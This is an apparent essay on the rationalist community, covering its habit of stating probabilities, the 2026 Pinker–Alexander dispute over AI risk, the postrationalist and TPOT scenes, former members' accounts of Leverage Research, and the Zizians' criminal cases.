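The name "rationalist" is much more common in writing about the community than in its members' writing for outsiders. Metz and Kriss both used it. Aaronson recommended two sympathetic accounts for understanding the rationalists, a New Yorker article from July 2020 and Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*. Journalists need a noun for the group they are describing, while Galef and Alexander could leave it out when writing about reasoning or AI without hiding anything.

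### Probabilities and prediction markets

The community's bloggers like to attach probabilities to their opinions. Alexander will give a war a 70% chance, rather than just call it likely, and later check the result. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Judging this takes dozens of forecasts, since an event with a 70% chance will fail to happen three times in ten. Soon after he returned to blogging in January 2021, Alexander publicly graded his old predictions about Trump so that readers could raise or lower their opinion of him.

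In a prediction market, many people trade a contract that pays, say, a dollar if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance, and people who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. During the fight with the Times, two forecasting sites offered to support Alexander by opening markets on whether the paper would reveal his name. One market's total trading volume reached the thousands. Alexander joked that he briefly had better decision-making technology for his quarrel with a newspaper than the CIA uses for some wars.

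Six years later, even an essay hostile to Alexander's conclusions could use such odds without explaining them. Pinker reported that Alexander had put the chance of human extinction by AI at one in five to one in three. To show how high this was, he remarked that it made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination, and linked to a market on Polymarket, a large betting site. Pinker could make the comparison because Alexander habitually stated odds.

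Both ideas began outside the rationalist community. Decades before LessWrong, psychologists tested people's calibration and weather forecasters gave percentage chances of rain. The University of Iowa ran a market on the 1988 presidential election, and Robin Hanson promoted prediction markets long before he and Yudkowsky shared a blog. A columnist who cites Polymarket today may have picked up the habit from finance, election forecasting or a sports-betting app.

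Coined terms are better evidence of the community's influence than general methods, because they are less likely to have come from elsewhere, even when the people using them don't know their origin. In 2013 Alexander noticed a poll in which 4% of Americans said that lizardmen run the Earth, and proposed "Lizardman's Constant" for the share of survey answers that people don't mean. His short story *Sort By Controversial* introduced the "scissor statement", a claim that tears groups apart because each side finds its own reading obvious. Others have since used the phrase for quarrels on social media.

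Surveys can also trace the blog's influence. In 2017, Rethink Charity asked effective altruists how they had first heard of the movement, and Slate Star Codex came fourth, just ahead of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. No comparable survey covers newspaper columnists. The rationalist community may well have helped make numerical forecasts fashionable, particularly in arguments about AI, but any estimate of its contribution is a guess.

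Its critics have not always accepted the practice. Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Pinker dismissed Alexander's odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points". The objection is reasonable for that particular number, because nobody can build up a record of forecasting human extinction, and good calibration on elections may not carry over to it. But if Alexander had only called extinction "possible" or "unlikely", a critic could not have compared either word with Marco Rubio's prospects.

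### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

Pinker had been sceptical of AI catastrophe since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In 2022 he and Alexander took opposite sides in a discussion about language models on Aaronson's blog. The argument turned personal on 20 September 2026, when Alexander, provoked by some of Pinker's posts on X, wrote there that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". Alexander challenged him to a public debate at any time and place, with an audience vote and money on the result.

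Alexander detailed his grievance the same day, accusing Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. He also wrote that he did not consider public debate a rationalist value and had never done it before.

Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined the challenge in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in Quillette. He compared the challenge to a duel and chose to fire into the ground. He argued that formal debates reduce a complicated question to two sides and reward put-downs over evidence. He considered bets a good way to test beliefs, but thought people should make them on predictions that someone can check, not on who wins over an audience. Pinker explicitly appealed to the rationalist community's own principles. "We're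 both rationalists", he wrote, committed to objective truth and wary of cognitive bias.

Pinker meant "rationalist" in its everyday sense. He later praised Alexander's commitment to rationality and effective altruism, "at least in their original, lower-case versions". With that qualification, he could share the ideals without joining either movement. It also shows that he expected the word to flatter Alexander without embarrassing himself. Five years after the Times article, a famous academic addressing a general readership could call himself a rationalist in the lower-case sense.

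Pinker wrote that he had never criticised Alexander or called him names such as "paranoid", that he admired him immensely, and that he was sorry for any offence. He still considered most doom scenarios preposterous, and said that rationalists ought to be able to tell an attack on an idea from an attack on a person. His denial doesn't fully answer the complaint, because Alexander had objected to attacks on a group, including some that other people had written and Pinker had passed on. It could be true both that Pinker never insulted Alexander by name and that he helped to spread insults about people like him.

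The remarks about sex and lifestyle that Alexander complained about are aimed at the people who hold a belief, and "unconventional lifestyles" recognisably describes the Bay Area rationalists. If such remarks persuade anyone, then belonging to the community makes its members less likely to get a fair hearing on AI. This can happen without the word "rationalist", which does not appear in the insults that Alexander listed.

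Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He conceded that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but cheerfully admitted that finding it had not been his purpose. He wrote that he had proposed a debate because California law forbids duels. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said it would be satisfying to read Pinker's sentences to him on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each, but that he would answer the arguments first.

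Pinker had argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He held that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that his case did not depend on a philosophical claim about intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He added that a general factor links the mental abilities of humans, other primates and even rats, and that AI models that improve at one task tend to improve at others.

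He then reviewed Pinker's predictions about AI. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019 that there would be further progress, guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at simple sums about trophies on a table, and doubted in 2023 that ChatGPT would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sums, and by the autumn of 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is the most characteristically rationalist part of the letter, because it grades a public intellectual as a forecaster. It is strong evidence that Pinker underestimated how fast AI would improve, but weaker evidence that smarter systems will want to kill anyone, the claim Pinker called preposterous.

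Pinker's long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out in Quillette on 23 November. He used Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?", as the heading of the first part and placed the massacre from *AI 2027* directly beneath it, turning the question back on Alexander. He also noted that the year *AI 2027* had called most likely was about six weeks away.

Four days later Robbins scored the contest between Pinker and Alexander in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and found "more evasion than quarrel". In her reading, both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. They disagree about what kind of thing AI is. She gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism, but took half of it back because he needed fifty pages to say so. She gave Alexander a point for defending calculation as such.

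The exchange is good evidence of Alexander's standing. In 2020 Pinker had signed a petition on his behalf, as one of thousands. In 2026 Pinker answered Alexander twice, the second time in an essay that takes most of an hour to read, and treated him throughout as an equal whose brilliance he envied. Podcasters and debating societies competed to host the two of them. Much of this took place in Quillette and on Substack, where readers were likely to know Alexander already, so it doesn't show how he would fare before a less friendly public. Still, Pinker used "doomer" as his label for criticizing Alexander and reserved "rationalist" for what they had in common.

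## Postrationalists and "this part of Twitter"

Alexander kept his ties to the rationalists as his audience grew. Other readers of the same essays decided the community was missing something important, and some began to call themselves postrationalists. Few respondents to the LessWrong census accepted the label, but the scene around it has its own writers and a yearly festival. The scene also drew a burst of press attention after a killing in December 2024.

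### A reading group in Berkeley

Gordon Worley's *A Short History of Postrationality* (2025), which began as a talk, traces the scene to a house party in Berkeley around 2014 or 2015. There, Worley talked with two friends, Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii, about Robert Kegan, a psychologist who studies how adults develop in the way they understand the world. He and Ashkii were still talking at sunrise. The friends then started a book club that met every two or three weeks.

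The postrationalists had a practical complaint. Many people they knew had taken workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, but Worley saw little improvement in the attendees' lives. They could reason carefully about a plan but had trouble following it. He concluded that thinking harder solves some problems, mostly ones nobody has thought about much before, and that rationalists had mistaken it for a strategy that always works.

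The club read *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a 1970s sports book that Worley thinks is really about Zen, and *Impro*, in which Keith Johnstone describes actors who put on a mask and come to inhabit its character. Members also read two of Kegan's books and practised the interview he uses to assess a person's stage of development on one another. Their online reading included David Chapman's book *Meaningness* and Ribbonfarm, a blog by Venkatesh Rao and others.

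Worley believes he introduced the word "postrationality" to the group. He had postmodernism in mind, which he thought could not have existed without the modern thought it built on. A reader pointed out earlier traces in Darcey Riley's 2014 post *Postrationality, Table of Contents* and in a map of the community that Alexander made the same year, which already included Chapman and Ribbonfarm. Worley admitted that he had forgotten Riley's post and asked people to treat his talk as one data point for a fuller history.

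Ribbonfarm's writers had reached similar ideas without coming through LessWrong. In the preface to a collection of his tweets, Rao credits his co-blogger Sarah Perry with starting "postrat twitter", one of many small scenes on Twitter in the mid-2010s. As the Berkeley friends got on with their lives, the conversation also moved to Twitter.

### What postrationalists claim

Postrationalists have no agreed doctrine, but one of their recurring claims is that explicit reasoning covers only part of what people know. A good tennis player can return a serve without being able to explain how, and may play worse when thinking about the angle of the wrist. Postrationalists think much of what people know about friendship, work and themselves is like this.

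Postrationalists also hold that people should use a system of thought when it fits the situation and set it aside when it doesn't. A system might be expected-value calculation, Christian ethics or a school of psychotherapy. Chapman calls the skill of moving between systems meta-rationality, and Worley thinks this is basically the same as postrationality.

The pseudonymous blogger eigenrobot, in *a postrationalist syllabus*, names *A bridge to meta-rationality vs civilizational collapse* as Chapman's most influential essay among postrationalists. The essay connects individual development with the history of institutions. In Kegan's scheme, many adults take their values from the people around them, some learn to live by a consistent system of their own, and a few come to see every such system as partial. Chapman wanted a "bridge" to help people reach that last stage, but eigenrobot notes that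 he left readers to work out how to build it.

Most rationalists would agree that a statistician needs judgement to decide whether a model suits a problem before relying on its answers. They would be more wary of the claim that ritual, emotion and the body carry knowledge.

Perry's essay *What is Ritual?*, which eigenrobot lists first on the syllabus, uses anthropology to explain how behaviour that looks irrational can be useful. One reader proposed adding Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which gives the example of people in the Amazon who spend days scraping, washing and boiling bitter cassava. The process removes cyanide, though the cooks may know only that their mothers did it this way. A sceptic who skipped the steps that seemed pointless could slowly poison the family.

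That example supports respecting old customs, but not every ritual. A tarot reading may help someone notice what she fears, even if the cards contain no information about her future. Postrationalists don't always say whether they mean that a practice is useful or that its followers' beliefs are true.

### Choosing a job

Suppose a programmer at an insurance company has an offer from a startup. It pays $30,000 a year less, but the founder tells her there is a 20% chance that her shares will be worth $1 million in four years.

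A rationalist would probably start with the arithmetic. She would give up $120,000 in salary for shares worth $200,000 on average, so the startup comes out $80,000 ahead. She would then distrust the founder's figure and look up how often similar companies succeed. If the true chance is 10%, the shares are worth $100,000 on average, and moving costs her $20,000. She breaks even at 12%. She would also estimate how much she would enjoy each job, and ask whether the offer appeals to her only because it is new.

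A postrationalist might do the same sums and then put them aside. Her stomach tightens whenever the founder speaks, and she takes this as a sign that she has noticed something she can't yet put into words. She spends a day at the office and sees that people stop talking when he walks in. The new job would also take her away from her ageing parents, which she thinks about in terms of duty, not dollars. If she decides to leave, she will hold a farewell dinner, because she expects a proper ending to help her commit to the new job.

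A good rationalist could accept nearly all of this. A tight stomach is evidence, and a day at the office is an easy way to get more. The rationalist and the postrationalist would disagree mainly if the visit turned up nothing. The rationalist would want to know how often such feelings had been right before. The postrationalist might turn the job down anyway, even though she couldn't justify the choice to anyone. Sometimes this would save her from a terrible boss. But fear of change and prejudice can both feel just like a warning about a person, and she can learn to tell them apart only by checking her hunches against what happens.

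When someone at his talk asked whether he had measured his progress, Worley said he had not, but that most of his days 15 years earlier had been a three or four out of ten and every day was now a nine. He gave rationality some of the credit and postrationality more, and added that much of it came from Buddhist practice. His ratings are weak evidence for the method, since lives improve over 15 years for many reasons.

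### "Rational Magic"

Tara Isabella Burton introduced the postrationalists to a wider readership in *Rational Magic* (2023), an essay for The New Atlantis, a magazine critical of technocracy. One of her main subjects was a young man she called Vogel, a pastor's son who had lost his faith as a teenager. He moved to Seattle, worked as a university janitor and eventually ran a rationalist reading group. He was very depressed, and reading Nietzsche gave him back a sense of beauty and hope. By the time Burton met him, he was interested in poetry, myth and Traditionalism, an esoteric school of religious thought.

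Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his time there to a "vitamin deficiency". He had put aside his personal desires and creative interests as irrational, and had screened potential friends for how much they would help him prevent global catastrophes. Depression and a stress-related stomach illness left him unable to work for several years, and he came to believe that the things he had given up were essential to him. He also came to see intuition as a powerful way to find out what is true, one that rationalists neglected because they associated it with "woo", their word for mystical nonsense. Another former senior employee of the centre, whom Burton did not name, found the work thrilling at first, but came to think it made people less interesting and turned them into bureaucrats of doing good.

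Leah Libresco Sargeant, who had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality and become a Catholic, told Burton that rationalists called unexplained spiritual cravings "pica", after the compulsion to eat dirt, which can be a sign that someone's diet lacks a nutrient. The postrationalists tried to satisfy such cravings with meditation, Tarot, Vajrayana Buddhism, custom-made rituals and "shadow work", in which people examine the parts of themselves they would rather not see.

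Burton was sympathetic, but she thought postrationalists cared about what religion could do for them and treated the truth of its claims as irrelevant. Sargeant compared this to trying a recreational drug. A postrationalist who prays to improve his mood, for example, is doing something different from a believer who prays because he thinks God exists. The objection is awkward for people who say they left the rationalists partly to find truths that explicit reasoning had missed.

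Burton's essay is better evidence of why people left than of how many did, since a journalist looking for interesting converts will find some. Alterman and his unnamed colleague were also describing life inside effective altruism, but their accounts still bear on whether "rationalist" had become a liability. They complained of depression, joyless work and a lack of beauty, and none of the people Burton profiled said the word had embarrassed or harmed them.

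### A scene without a central site

Burton treated "this part of Twitter", or TPOT, as another name for the postrationalists. Rao describes it as a later scene, partly descended from postrat Twitter, that took shape around 2018. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, calls it a loose group of people who follow one another and share interests in ideas and technology. TPOT grew during the pandemic, when people had little choice but to socialise online. It has no forum of its own and no founding essays that everyone has read. Much of the conversation happens in private group chats.

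People in the scene recognise one another partly by how they write. They mix in-jokes with sincere reflections, sometimes in the same sentence, and many use pseudonyms. Vogel once advised his followers to get over their fear of missing out by contemplating the love stories of their rodent-like ancestors. A favourite encouragement is "You can just do things", and "agentic" is high praise for someone who does. Many also like to write at length, and in December 2019 Rao helped start an event in which people encouraged one another to write threads of 100 tweets, partly to annoy those who complained about long threads. Readers could reply to a single tweet in a thread, or quote it to start an argument of their own.

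Vibecamp, the scene's festival, was a joke before anyone had booked a site. In *why vibecamp*, mattiasinspace recalls seeing absurd pictures captioned as visions of the event and only later realising that it was real and had tickets. A small team had rented a summer camp two hours from Austin, Texas. About 400 people attended that first gathering in 2022, according to *Vibecamp*, a directory entry by Network States of the Internet. The festival moved to Maryland the next year, and more than 600 people went, according to Rosenstock (2023).

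Not everyone in the scene was a postrationalist. Shen, in *157*, a newsletter about his visit to the second Vibecamp, listed gamers, furries and AI doomers among the people a visitor might meet, and felt adjacent to the scene himself. Rosenstock followed the Twitter discussion after Vibecamp, which included a lot of unhappy talk about status. He went to Jesscamp, a smaller, similar gathering, but does not call himself a postrationalist and came close to rationalism only through effective altruism.

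The festival has lasted longer than some of the online conversation that produced it. Vibecamp held its fourth main gathering in June 2025, and its organisers scheduled a fifth for June 2026. Rao decided to leave Twitter in 2022, when Elon Musk's purchase became certain. He still reads the site but rarely posts, and doubts that public spaces like the old Twitter will ever return. In 2025 Worley described the postrationalist community as splintered and too big to be one thing. Friendships alone can keep a camp in Maryland going, so Vibecamp's survival doesn't show that many guests still care about Chapman or Perry.

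### The press finds TPOT

In December 2024 police arrested Luigi Mangione, a 26-year-old former data engineer, for the killing of the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. Reporters and amateur investigators went through his social media accounts. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The mysterious ideology of Luigi Mangione* (2024) that he was interested in rationalism, effective altruism and self-improvement, and that he followed people as different as the podcaster Joe Rogan and the socialist politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

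Commentators struggled to name this mixture. The journalist Robert Evans called Mangione the "first grey tribe shooter", using Alexander's term for tech-loving, often libertarian people who fit neither the American left nor the right. Others called him "TPOT adjacent". The newsletter writer Max Read placed him near both groups, and called TPOT "so annoying and difficult to sum up" that he would have to devote a newsletter to it. The Independent's *The 'grey tribe' leanings of alleged murderer Mangione* used "the rationalist movement" as another name for the same subculture.

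Outsiders who looked up the scene got a distorted picture. A Know Your Meme explainer called TPOT a "centralized" community and named the podcasters Lex Fridman and Andrew Huberman among the people who embodied its interests. The site's own entry had described TPOT as decentralised, which is much more accurate.

The evidence that Mangione belonged to the scene was thin. The Los Angeles Times interviewed Gurwinder Bhogal, a writer whose newsletter Mangione had supported. Mangione had complained to him that the people around him were on a different wavelength, and had urged him to arrange group calls about rationalism, Stoicism and effective altruism, which never happened. He sounds like someone still looking for a community. He also gave four stars to the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Eigenrobot's syllabus lists it too, but plenty of people with no connection to TPOT have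 read it.

There was even less evidence that these ideas led to the killing. The Independent, in an article by a writer who knew the subculture well, found little sign that its worldview had inspired the killing, at least directly. The document police found with Mangione condemned the insurer's profits and the cost of American health care, which are not central rationalist concerns.

The episode shows how easily a loose label can attach to someone. TPOT has no membership list, so nobody could prove that Mangione was not part of it, and people in the scene argued over whether to count him. Rationalists also got some of the attention, because people usually describe TPOT to outsiders as an offshoot of rationalism. The coverage was unwelcome, but there is no sign that any particular rationalist lost a job or a chance to be heard because of it.

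### Objections to postrationalism

Many rationalists think that postrationalists are rejecting a caricature. Yudkowsky described rationality as the art of winning, and by that definition, using meditation or intuition is rational if it helps people reach their goals. The Sequences also include an essay arguing that strong emotions can be rational when they respond to the facts. On this view, the programmer who listened to her stomach was acting rationally.

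Worley has heard this objection many times. He grants that an ideal rationality could include everything he wants, but says actual rationalists behave differently. He thinks the typical rationalist is secretly a logical positivist, by which he means someone who believes that enough careful thought could produce a complete, mathematical account of the world. Most philosophers gave up logical positivism in the mid-twentieth century. Many rationalists say they reject it too, but Worley thinks they still act as if it were true.

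That reply is hard to test, and he admits that it sometimes means he has to psychoanalyse the people he disagrees with. One reader compared the problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which matters a great deal to logicians but has almost no effect on school mathematics. Worley answered that the error is usually harmless but could matter in AI safety, where anyone trying to prove that an AI will act for human benefit has to define ideas that people normally leave vague because they already share them. This is his best example because it identifies a task where the supposed mistake could cause problems, though it doesn't show that rationalists have made the mistake.

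He also thinks rationalists' humility is shallow. They attach probabilities to their beliefs, but he wants them to doubt the framework in which they form those beliefs, down to whether the thermos in his hand is a thermos. He summed up the end point as "I don't know anything, but I'm going to get on with my life anyway." This attitude may be healthy, but it is less useful than a rough probability for choosing between two jobs.

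*Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous essay, is harsher, arguing that postrationalists deliberately obscure their ideas and purposes so that nobody can pin them down. This charge fits the scene's jokes better than its essays. Eigenrobot's syllabus opens with the joke that postrationalism "does not, has not, and never will exist", but a long reading list follows, with notes on why each major work matters. A critic can disagree with Chapman's bridge essay or Perry's theory of ritual as easily as with anything on LessWrong.

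Worley's own complaint is more damaging. He regretted the word "postrationality" almost as soon as he coined it, because it gave cover to people who had never learned to reason carefully. A trained rationalist who says that people must bring their understanding into their bodies can sound just like someone who dislikes thinking. To explain how this happened, he cited Chapman's essay on subcultures, in which a few enthusiasts create something, a larger crowd comes to enjoy it, and opportunists arrive to exploit the crowd. He would prefer people to train as rationalists first and then learn the limits of those methods.

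A LessWrong user with some experience of postrationalist meetups came to a similar conclusion. The user had met some people who were indistinguishable from rationalists, some with ordinary opinions who didn't think much about how they formed them, and some who believed in astrology or UFOs. The user guessed that the rationalist approach is right about 80% of the time and common sense is better for the rest, but that few postrationalists switch between them at the right moments. Another user defended postrationalists, saying that in their experience a typical one is a rationalist who has learned to act on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and who can tell when a decision should rest on what feels right. This second user thought the ability was valuable and uncommon among rationalists.

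Both relied only on impressions, but the defence describes a skill that someone could test. If postrationalists know when to trust a feeling, their hunches about people or projects should be right more often than those of rationalists with similar experience. Worley's training requirement fits his own friends better than the wider scene. He says the Ribbonfarm writers reached these ideas from another direction, so some of the most admired postrationalist writing came from people who had not trained in the rationalist community.

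Rationalists may also have absorbed the useful parts of postrationalism. Worley once wrote on LessWrong that they had taken in some of the early postrationalist insights, leaving him less to push back against. The Center for Applied Rationality often used Circling, a group exercise in which people attend closely to what they and others are feeling. A large rationalist meetup that Burton attended in 2018 included a talk on Tarot. Not all such practices were borrowed, though. Rationalists were singing together at Secular Solstice before Worley's book club first met. Where rationalists did learn from postrationalists, the criticism had some merit.

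### A changed mind or a changed label

Several of these people changed their minds. Alterman came to trust intuitions he had once dismissed, and Worley took up Zen. Both can describe what they now do differently, and both would have changed just as much if nobody had coined the word "postrationalist".

Other people may have changed only the label. Someone can keep the same friends, read the same blogs and make decisions the same way, but still answer "more of a postrat, really" when a stranger asks. This lets them claim the rationalists' reading while distancing themselves from the rationalists' awkwardness. The meetup guests who seemed indistinguishable from rationalists might fit this description, though some may never have used either name. A simple way to tell the two groups apart would be to ask each person for one decision they would have made differently before.

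"Postrationalist" is a poor choice for anyone trying to escape the reputation of "rationalist", because it contains the old name and explaining it to a stranger means explaining the rationalists first. Either "metatribe", whose dawn Alterman announced in 2020, or "liminal web", which others use, would be better for that. Worley has said he wanted a word for people who think rationalists get many things right but fail in predictable ways, and "postrationalist" suits that purpose well.

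The new name also had many of the old one's problems. Worley regrets it and Rosenstock declines it. Rao calls himself "a sort of distant uncle" to TPOT and says others awkwardly wrote his blog into its founding myth. They had no scandal comparable to FTX to distance themselves from, so their reluctance suggests that many people in these circles would avoid almost any group name. eigenrobot's syllabus for postrationalists even includes Graham's *Keep Your Identity Small*.

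## Former members' accounts, the Zizians and the word "cult"

The postrationalists mostly objected to the community's ideas about reasoning. Other people kept those ideas but doubted that the community lived up to its name. Sarah Constantin, who lived among the Berkeley rationalists, was an early example. In *The Craft is Not The Community* (2017), she called the "Rationalist Community" there "increasingly ill-named", because what it really valued was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos".

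She meant this largely as praise. She had friends for neighbours, wanted to live in a haven for outcasts, and hoped to raise children with more freedom than most American parents allow. But she complained that the community was bad at projects aimed at the outside world. A company or laboratory has to be able to reject people for incompetence, which a home must not do. AI research therefore needs the best scientists available, whoever their friends are. Rationalists had founded successful startups, but almost never by hiring only one another.

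Constantin also doubted that a close social life in Berkeley made anyone more rational. She first recalled that members did no better than other educated people on a standard test of cognitive bias, then corrected herself. Respondents to the 2012 LessWrong survey did significantly better on such questions than the participants in the original studies. That result gives some support to the name "rationalist", although the respondents were readers of a website, many of whom had never lived in Berkeley.

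Her remedy was to separate the projects from the community rather than leave it or choose a new name. One reader suspected that she hadn't come across the community's more useful projects. Another critic, in *The Craft & The Community*, compiled a list of complaints about the rationalists that was meant to be the most comprehensive so far, but insisted that it was not a rejection of them.

Constantin thought personality cults were a form of entertainment, which people enjoy for much the same reasons they enjoy falling in love. She wanted people to judge them by their effects on those involved and to stop treating them as attempts to save the world. Four years later, two women described organisations in which work, friendship and saving the world had become very hard to separate.

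### Two accounts from 2021

Leverage Research was a small organisation, led by Geoff Anders, that aimed to improve the world as effectively as it could. Its members lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and later in Oakland, and many studied psychology in the hope of making people more capable. The core project fell apart in 2019. Two years later, while Anders was seeking money for a new version of Leverage, the LessWrong post *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* collected facts that people close to the old one knew but nobody had published in one place.

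Zoe Curzi, a former member, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on Medium on 13 October 2021, alleging that her time in the group had done her lasting psychological harm. By her account, colleagues probed one another's minds in long sessions, some came to fear that rival groups had planted "demons" in them, and people felt pressured to keep quiet after the project ended.

Ten days later Anders discussed the matter with Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and a transcript appeared on LessWrong. That December, Leverage's former head of operations published a long defence of attempting hard things.

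Later reporting by Ozy Brennan, an animal welfare researcher and science fiction writer, supports much of Curzi's description but suggests that people's experiences varied widely. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan interviewed people who had been at Leverage, who blamed no single wrongdoer. Some of its research groups stayed basically normal to the end. In others, a trainer might break a colleague down in a six-hour session, then lie awake with panic attacks caused by a session she had undergone herself. Other people's belief in magic could complicate even deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries.

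Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, posted her own account on LessWrong within days of Curzi's. She had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and had a psychotic episode in 2017. She alleged that secrecy and constant talk of catastrophe at MIRI and around CFAR had contributed to her breakdown and to other people's, and she drew parallels with Leverage. Scott Alexander replied that a separate social circle she had belonged to was more to blame. Others thought the comparison with Leverage was unfair.

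An outsider can't settle that dispute. Psychosis often first appears in people's twenties, and many people in these circles were that age, so some would have had breakdowns whatever their employers did. Nobody has compared the number of breakdowns with the number expected among similar people elsewhere.

Neither woman wrote mainly to renounce a label. Curzi wrote about her former employer, Leverage, which stood at some distance from the rationalists. Its members found it hard to talk about their work at rationalist parties, where they had to justify or apologise for it, so they went to fewer. Taylor stayed in contact with the community. When Brennan interviewed her in 2025, she spoke of rationalists in the third person: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." That might suggest distance, but a member could easily have said the same.

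People have kept referring to the former members' accounts long after they were published. For example, a post or comment from April 2026 links to *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, the LessWrong discussion of her account.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group around Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz and had taken part in rationalist events before turning against the organisations that ran them. In November 2019, LaSota and three others blockaded a CFAR gathering in the woods north of San Francisco, and police arrested them. Authorities allege that LaSota later faked her death to evade the charges.

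Outsiders coined the name "Zizian". LaSota rejects it and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, according to court filings described in ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

Authorities have linked the Zizians to six deaths, including those of two members. In 2022 members allegedly attacked their landlord in California, Curtis Lind, who shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian. On the last day of that year, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 a man stabbed Lind to death shortly before he was to testify about the earlier attack. Days later a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a Zizian, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont.

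Seven Zizians were awaiting trial in three states in February 2026, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). The cases have moved slowly since then.

In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and to three related charges. The U.S. Department of Justice is seeking the death penalty. In July, Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reported that her lawyer had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and received little of it, and that the judge had set no deadline for pretrial motions.

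Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge in California over Lind's death. Two others, Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, face charges over the 2022 attack on Lind. They are also accused of murdering Borhanian. Lind fired the shots, but under California's felony murder rule, people who commit a serious crime can be held responsible for a death during it. Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty. Their case had stalled by early 2026 while the court considered Dao's mental competence and, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Zizian' suspect to represent self at trial*, a complaint about Dao's housing in jail.

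Michelle Zajko was already in jail in Maryland when Pennsylvania prosecutors charged her in June 2026 with murdering her parents. She denies it and has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself. The prosecutor said she had not acted alone.

Zajko, LaSota and a third defendant, Daniel Blank, also face gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland. One of the three left jail on bail in February (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026). LaSota is separately charged in federal court with possessing guns while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. In March, her lawyer told the court that she might be unable to understand the proceedings, citing her claim that a judge belonged to an organised crime ring (CP24, 2026). She wanted to represent herself, and by November she was going to, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*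 (Fenton, 2026). Authorities describe her as the group's leader, but she is not charged with murder in these cases.

### What the headlines named

The killings of January 2025 made the Zizians famous. WIRED titled its long account *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians*, and The Guardian titled its article *They wanted to save us from a dark AI future. Then six people were killed*. Both articles explained the group's roots among the rationalists, but neither headline included the word "rationalist".

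Some people who read whole articles would not have seen the word "rationalist" either. The Associated Press report that WHYY carried a year later never uses it. The report lists the group's apparent beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, and mentions the CFAR blockade only as a protest in California. In the Washington Examiner, *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026) described the Zizians as "techno-progressives" whose shared mission was to stop the rise of AI.

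Coverage like this is more likely to damage people who warn about AI than people who call themselves rationalists, though many are both. A legislator could associate even a policy researcher who has never read LessWrong with a "doomsday death cult". Opponents of AI safety cited the community's violent and abusive offshoots again when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026.

The name "Zizian" harmed the group more directly. In February 2025 a landowner in western Maryland found strangers dressed in black living in box trucks near his home and called the police. A dispatcher told the state trooper, Brandon Jeffries, about an Associated Press article on the Zizians published the day before, and Jeffries told the landowner to look the group up. LaSota said they were willing to leave. Jeffries later testified that the news coverage, the group's ammunition belts and the chains on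 their tyres had heightened his suspicions, and that he had wanted to identify them before letting them go. Blank's lawyer has since argued that he should not be held in jail because of the people he was with. There is no comparable testimony about the word "rationalist".

Rationalists usually answered that the group had turned on them years earlier, and the 2019 blockade is good evidence for that. But people can reject a community and still act on ideas they learned in it. Brennan, who belongs to the community, discussed this possibility in August 2025 in a magazine friendly to rationalists, under a headline that put "rationalist" and "cult" side by side.

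### Brennan's explanation

Brennan interviewed ten people who had been involved with the Zizians, Leverage, a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus and similar groups, as well as people who remembered the community's early years. Former members accuse Black Lotus's leader of serious abuse. By Brennan's count, the community had hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups seem to have harmed nobody. Brennan mostly called the harmful ones "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing about what a cult is.

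Brennan's explanation begins with Yudkowsky's essays, the Sequences. Brennan thought they implicitly promise that readers can learn an art of thinking better, that it will solve their problems, and that those who master it will help decide humanity's future. People who believe this arrive hoping for an authority who will remake their minds and give them a part in shaping that future, but they find ordinary people whose methods they could have learned from a statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Brennan did not accuse Yudkowsky of wanting a cult. Yudkowsky has kept away from organising the community and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

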